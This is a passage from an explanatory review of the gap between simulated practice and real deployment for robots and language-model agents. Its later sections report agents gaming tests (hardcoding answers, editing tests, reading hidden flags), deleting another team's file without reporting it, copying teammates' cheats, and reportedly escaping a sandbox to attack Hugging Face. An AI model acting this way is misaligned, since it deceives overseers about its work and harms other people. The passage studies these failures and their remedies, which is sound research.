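A cloned policy that succeeds as often as its demonstrator at normal speed may still be much less robust. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, tested this entirely in simulation. A humanoid robot had to pick up a parcel, turn it and insert it into an opening with 10 millimetres of clearance on each side. A hand-written program, not a person, provided the 297 successful demonstrations, at speeds from half to double the normal speed.

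They trained three clones that differed only in their random starting weights. The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts.

| Speed | Expert | Clone A | Clone B | Clone C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 100 | 70 | 62 |
| 1.5 times normal | 99 | 91 | 58 | 44 |
| Double | 84 | 53 | 36 | 14 |

Clone A was 31 percentage points behind the expert at double speed (95 per cent interval 18 to 44 points) and 16 points behind at half speed. The clone's demonstrations covered this whole range, so a complete lack of fast or slow examples can't explain its failures. In 35 of its 47 failures at double speed, the parcel ended up misaligned after insertion.

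Raising the number of demonstrations from 100 to 297 increased clone A's success rate from 44 to 100 per cent at normal speed, but only from 44 to 53 per cent at double speed. Testing only at normal speed would have hidden the difference between the clone and its expert.

The size of the effect on hardware is unknown. The simulated parcel always had the same friction, and the clones received its exact position instead of camera images. They also lacked the corrections that SAIL uses. The result is a reason to avoid judging a clone at a single speed, but it doesn't show that accelerated robots in general will fail.

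### What real practice can overfit to

A policy that practises on real hardware cannot exploit a simulator, but it can still overfit to the place where it practises. Amin and colleagues collected each task's practice data in the setting where they later tested the policy. In their strictest test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The test used a single orange T-shirt, which always started flat on the table in the same difficult position. The result shows that practice can remove a particular fault, but not that the robot would avoid that fault with other shirts.

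The policy might come to depend on the lighting, the height of the table or the stiffness of one brand of cardboard. In Zhou and colleagues' Breakout experiment, even an agent that had practised through a real camera failed when its view shifted by five pixels. π∗0.6 is probably less fragile because its early training covered many robots and tasks, but a test in the setting where it practised can't measure this.

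Physical Intelligence also ran the robot for longer periods outside the laboratory. It folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. The laundry run is better evidence of generalisation, because the box policy had practised in the factory. However, the company gives no success rate for the laundry run and no comparison with the policy before practice. A stronger test would compare the policies from before and after practice in several unfamiliar homes. Practising in many rooms with many objects would help a policy generalise, much as domain randomization does in a simulator.

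A robot can also overfit to the way its developers measure success. An automatic detector may reward attempts that only look successful, as happened with the robot learning to put a lid on a pot. Amin and colleagues instead used human judges, who checked things like the quality of a fold or damage to a box. This makes crude errors less likely, but practice can still worsen qualities that the judges don't assess. For espresso, success meant completing every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as a spill. A robot could have improved its score by tamping the coffee badly to save time, even if the coffee was worse.

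## Language-model agents trained on simulated users and software tasks

A language model can practise changing a flight booking or fixing a bug entirely on a computer, but the practice still takes place in a simulator. A second language model plays the customer, a small database replaces the airline's records, and automatic tests replace the people who will use the repaired software. A model that learns to succeed with these substitutes may still fail with real customers, airline systems or software users.

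### From imitating text to practising tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then train it on worked examples, such as a bug report followed by the corrected code. Both stages are forms of behavioural cloning.

In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts a task and a grader scores the result. The grader may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, another language model, or a program that inspects the database after a conversation with a simulated customer ends. One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the scores.

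Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times and two of its fixes pass the tests. If a pass earns one point and a failure earns none, the average score is 0.25. The two passing attempts score 0.75 above the average and the other six score 0.25 below it, so training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that task.

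### Does practice add abilities?

If a model learns only from tasks it sometimes solves, reinforcement learning might make it more reliable without teaching it anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many.

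An invented test shows how this can happen. Half of its problems are easier and half are harder.

| | Success per attempt, easier half | Success per attempt, harder half | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

Training more than doubles this model's first-attempt accuracy but nearly halves the range of problems it can solve. The easier problems supply most of the rewards, so training favours the methods that work on them, and the model tries other methods less often.

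Yue and colleagues also found that the original models already assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they inspected, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result.

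The main reply is that the models had not been trained for long enough, or on varied enough tasks. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original never solved, no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

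Both results can be right. A model gets no training signal from a task it always fails, but it can learn part of the skill from an easier task and then occasionally succeed on the harder one. Salimans and Chen's agent learned Montezuma's Revenge in a similar way, by mastering short stretches first. A narrow set of training problems provides fewer of these easier tasks.

Evidence from 2026 has not settled the question. Verma's experiment, in which first-attempt accuracy rose while success within 64 attempts fell, supports Yue and colleagues. It is unclear whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts against them, because the company has disclosed too little about the training to show what reinforcement learning contributed.

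The distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one matters less for many jobs than it does in mathematics. A customer-service agent usually gets one chance to cancel the right flight, so greater reliability is a real improvement even if the model could already do the task occasionally.

### Where the practice differs from the job

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a framework from robotics to divide the differences between practice environments and real work into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. An airline's customer-service agent could encounter all four kinds of difference.

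Observations are what the agent reads. It may have practised on clear requests in English, while real customers make typing errors or write in other languages. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models understood requests in other languages and chose the right tool (a function the agent can call, such as a flight search), but filled in its fields in the customer's language when the system accepted only English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 per cent in English to 28.5 per cent in Chinese, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. Poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main cause, because all five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they had presumably learned from much less Igbo text.

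A language-model agent acts by calling tools, and the tools in the simulator may differ from the real ones. For example, an airline's agent might train with one tool for cancelling a booking, while the real system might have two with the same name, one of which has an incorrect description left over from an earlier version.

A transition is what happens after an action. A simulated refund goes through immediately, but a real payment system may time out or return an incomplete record.

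Rewards differ when the score leaves out something the airline cares about. If the agent earns a point whenever the final booking is correct, training does not discourage it from using a slow, expensive search tool when a cheaper one would work.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such differences on 21 models. It added 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 tasks, basing each disturbance on a fault reported by software developers or on published research. Typing errors and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. Failed tool calls reduced it by about 30 per cent, and misleading names or descriptions of a tool's cost and speed by about 40 per cent. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The small effect of typing errors and rewording doesn't conflict with the multilingual results, because the disturbances did not include other languages.

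The same team tried domain randomization as a remedy. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on nearly 4,000 disturbed tasks and compared it with one trained by the same method on clean tasks. The model trained on disturbed tasks recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy lost to misleading tool information. It also recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy lost to failed tool calls, although its training had included no such failures. Both models had an accuracy of about 64 per cent on clean tasks.

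Zhou, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training made the model more persistent. The model improved on a problem it had not practised, but it could probably already try again before the training, so the result is consistent with either side of the dispute over new abilities.

The test may reward too much persistence. The first tool call always fails, and the model earns full marks if it then makes the correct call. In a real payment system, a refund that times out may have gone through anyway, and a second call could pay the customer twice. An agent trained directly on this score could learn to repeat every failed call without checking what had happened.

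### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench, a widely used test, simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to change a database. At the end, a program awards a point if the database matches the expected result.

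In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the customer's role in 165 tasks with the agent GPT-5.2. They compared these conversations with those of 31 simulated customers on the same tasks with the same agent. The table compares the people with one of the simulators, GPT-4o. Its figures are percentages of the customer's messages.

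| Type of message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switches to a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Simulated customers were also more patient than people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to accuse the agent of being unhelpful, while simulators tended to suggest politely that it try something else. The researchers identified these reactions by matching words and phrases, so the rates are approximate.

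Many simulators also gave the agent more information than people did, so it had less need to ask questions. A person might ask for help with a return and mention only a first name, whereas a simulator might give a full name, an email address and an order number at once. UserLM-8B, a model built to imitate users, included 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

Honesty is harder to compare because the participants were playing customers from written instructions. The study therefore did not measure how often real customers hide a mistake or falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. An agent could do well with both groups and still be easy for real customers to deceive.

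The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8 per cent of tasks. That 14-point difference is partly a result of picking the highest of many simulators. The agent succeeded less often with the four specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions.

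An overall average can hide larger errors on particular groups of tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks by how often GPT-4o had completed them in five runs with a simulated customer. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with only 39.0 per cent on tasks it had completed in three of the five runs. The simulator therefore underestimated GPT-4o's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

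Chance may explain some of the first error. A task with a true success rate of 31 per cent has about a 16 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, and selecting tasks that failed every time favours unlucky ones, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse. This selection effect does not readily explain the shortfall on the moderately difficult tasks, whose simulated scores were not extreme.

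Results also depended on who the customer was, which tests with a single simulated customer cannot show. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though only 22 participants in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

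Changing the simulator can change an agent's score. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests on all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen the test during training. Either way, a nine-point gap between two agents tested with different simulators is weak evidence that one agent is better.

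It is less clear whether replacing simulators with people would change which agent ranks first, because both studies used a single agent for their main comparison with people. The ranking would change if some agents cope much better than others with impatient or vague customers, which is plausible, but neither comparison measured this.

### What the automatic score misses

The program that checks the database is also an imperfect substitute for a customer's judgement. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, participants judged the outcome successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it had passed. The automatic score was therefore almost no guide to whether a customer thought the task was done.

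Participants' judgements and the program's database check catch different failures. A participant may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent charged the wrong card, which the database check would catch. But the program may reject a valid solution that its designers did not expect, and it awards a point for a correct booking even if the conversation was so frustrating that the customer would never return.

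Using another language model as the judge did not solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than participants did and overestimated their willingness to use it again, but slightly underestimated how often the agent completed the task.

The team also rewrote a simulated customer's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, to try to make it more realistic. On 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The average error in the success rates it produced, across tasks of different difficulty, rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

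Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. This costs much less than repeating every test with people. Developers should also report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

These studies tested agents without training them against the simulated customers. Training could widen the gap, because reinforcement learning would favour whatever works on a patient, talkative customer. For example, an agent might learn to wait for the order number instead of asking for it, since the simulated customer usually provides it.

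### Environments generated by a language model

A language model can also generate the rest of the environment, including the tasks, the database contents and the result of each tool call. It then serves as a text-based world model, so developers do not have to build a working copy of every system an agent might use.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, DreamGym, in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. One model uses written reasoning to predict the result of each of the agent's actions and whether the agent has succeeded. Agents trained only on these generated interactions performed as well as agents trained by standard reinforcement learning in the target environments. Further training in those environments then improved the DreamGym agents, with far fewer interactions than usual.

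The gains therefore persisted when the environment changed, unlike those of many policies trained inside Ha and Schmidhuber's learned simulation of Doom. But the target environments were also benchmarks. One of them, WebArena, consists of working copies of websites that researchers run on their own computers. These results show that practice in a generated environment can transfer to a more exact simulator, but they are weaker evidence that it transfers to live websites with changing pages and real customers.

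A generated environment can also contain errors that a program would not make. A database rejects a second sale of the same seat, but a language model simulating the database may fail to track the first sale and allow the second. An agent that practises in this environment could learn that it doesn't need to check for free seats.

The model used to generate an environment can make it unrealistically tidy. When Zhou, Yuan and colleagues wanted customer requests with typing errors for *AgentRobustBench*, they found that stronger models tended to correct the errors silently or refuse to add them, so they used an older model, GPT-4o mini, for that part of the test.

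### Passing tests without solving the task

Software tests run a program on selected inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts any list of names, and the tests check three lists. The agent can pass by writing a program that stores the three sorted lists and returns the one each test expects. That program fails on every other list.

An agent can also edit the tests so that they always pass, or look for a solution that someone else has published. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the second tactic "solution contamination" when the agent uses information that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to represent. For example, an agent repairing an old version of a program might download a newer version that already fixes the bug.

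Researchers call this reward hacking. It is the software form of simulator exploitation, and training can reinforce it. In the earlier example of eight attempts to fix a bug, the two that passed might both have done so by cheating. GRPO would still make them more likely, because it receives only the scores.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can inflate a result. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag, and had every attempt audited. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, and one model's pass rate was five times its rate without cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the testing system's files.

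An agent can't store the answers to hidden tests, because it has never seen them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried using such tests to detect cheating in a programming environment designed to make cheating easy. Adding them improved detection only minimally, whereas a language model that read the agent's work was highly effective in clear cases. One probable reason is that an honest program with a mistake also fails hidden tests, so a failure does not prove that the agent cheated. Hidden tests may still be useful for scoring, because they deny a point to both cheating programs and honest ones with mistakes.

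### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

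| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best models are uncertain, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But uncertainty of that size could not explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The low rates show that training capable agents does not inevitably make them cheat often.

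A low rate of cheating on these scenarios may not hold on harder work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from information stored near the task. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is still achievable.

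Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated without having seen anyone else's work. The share was 94 per cent among those that saw that a teammate had cheated and had its work accepted.

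The cheating carried over to new problems. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore greatly understate how often agents cheat in a team.

The consequences can extend beyond the test. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

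### What reduces cheating

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it. Models that kept cheating also shifted from searching the internet towards probing the testing system, which could make the cheating harder to notice. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit research institute MIRI, describes agents that mention such a prohibition in their reasoning and then break it.

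Making the environment harder to exploit worked better in Thaman's tests. The published summary of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The agents completed as many tasks as before. One such change is to keep the scoring program where the agent cannot edit it. Changes like this remove known opportunities to cheat but, like patches to a physics engine, leave any that nobody has found.

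Reading the agents' reasoning can help find the rest. In 72 per cent of the cheating episodes Thaman identified, the agent wrote out a justification, often presenting the shortcut as a legitimate solution. This method misses agents that cheat without explaining themselves, so it works best alongside checks of what they did.

Vaid found that most agents working in teams copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 per cent still cheated. This suggests that developers should remove rejected cheats from the shared record before other agents can read them.
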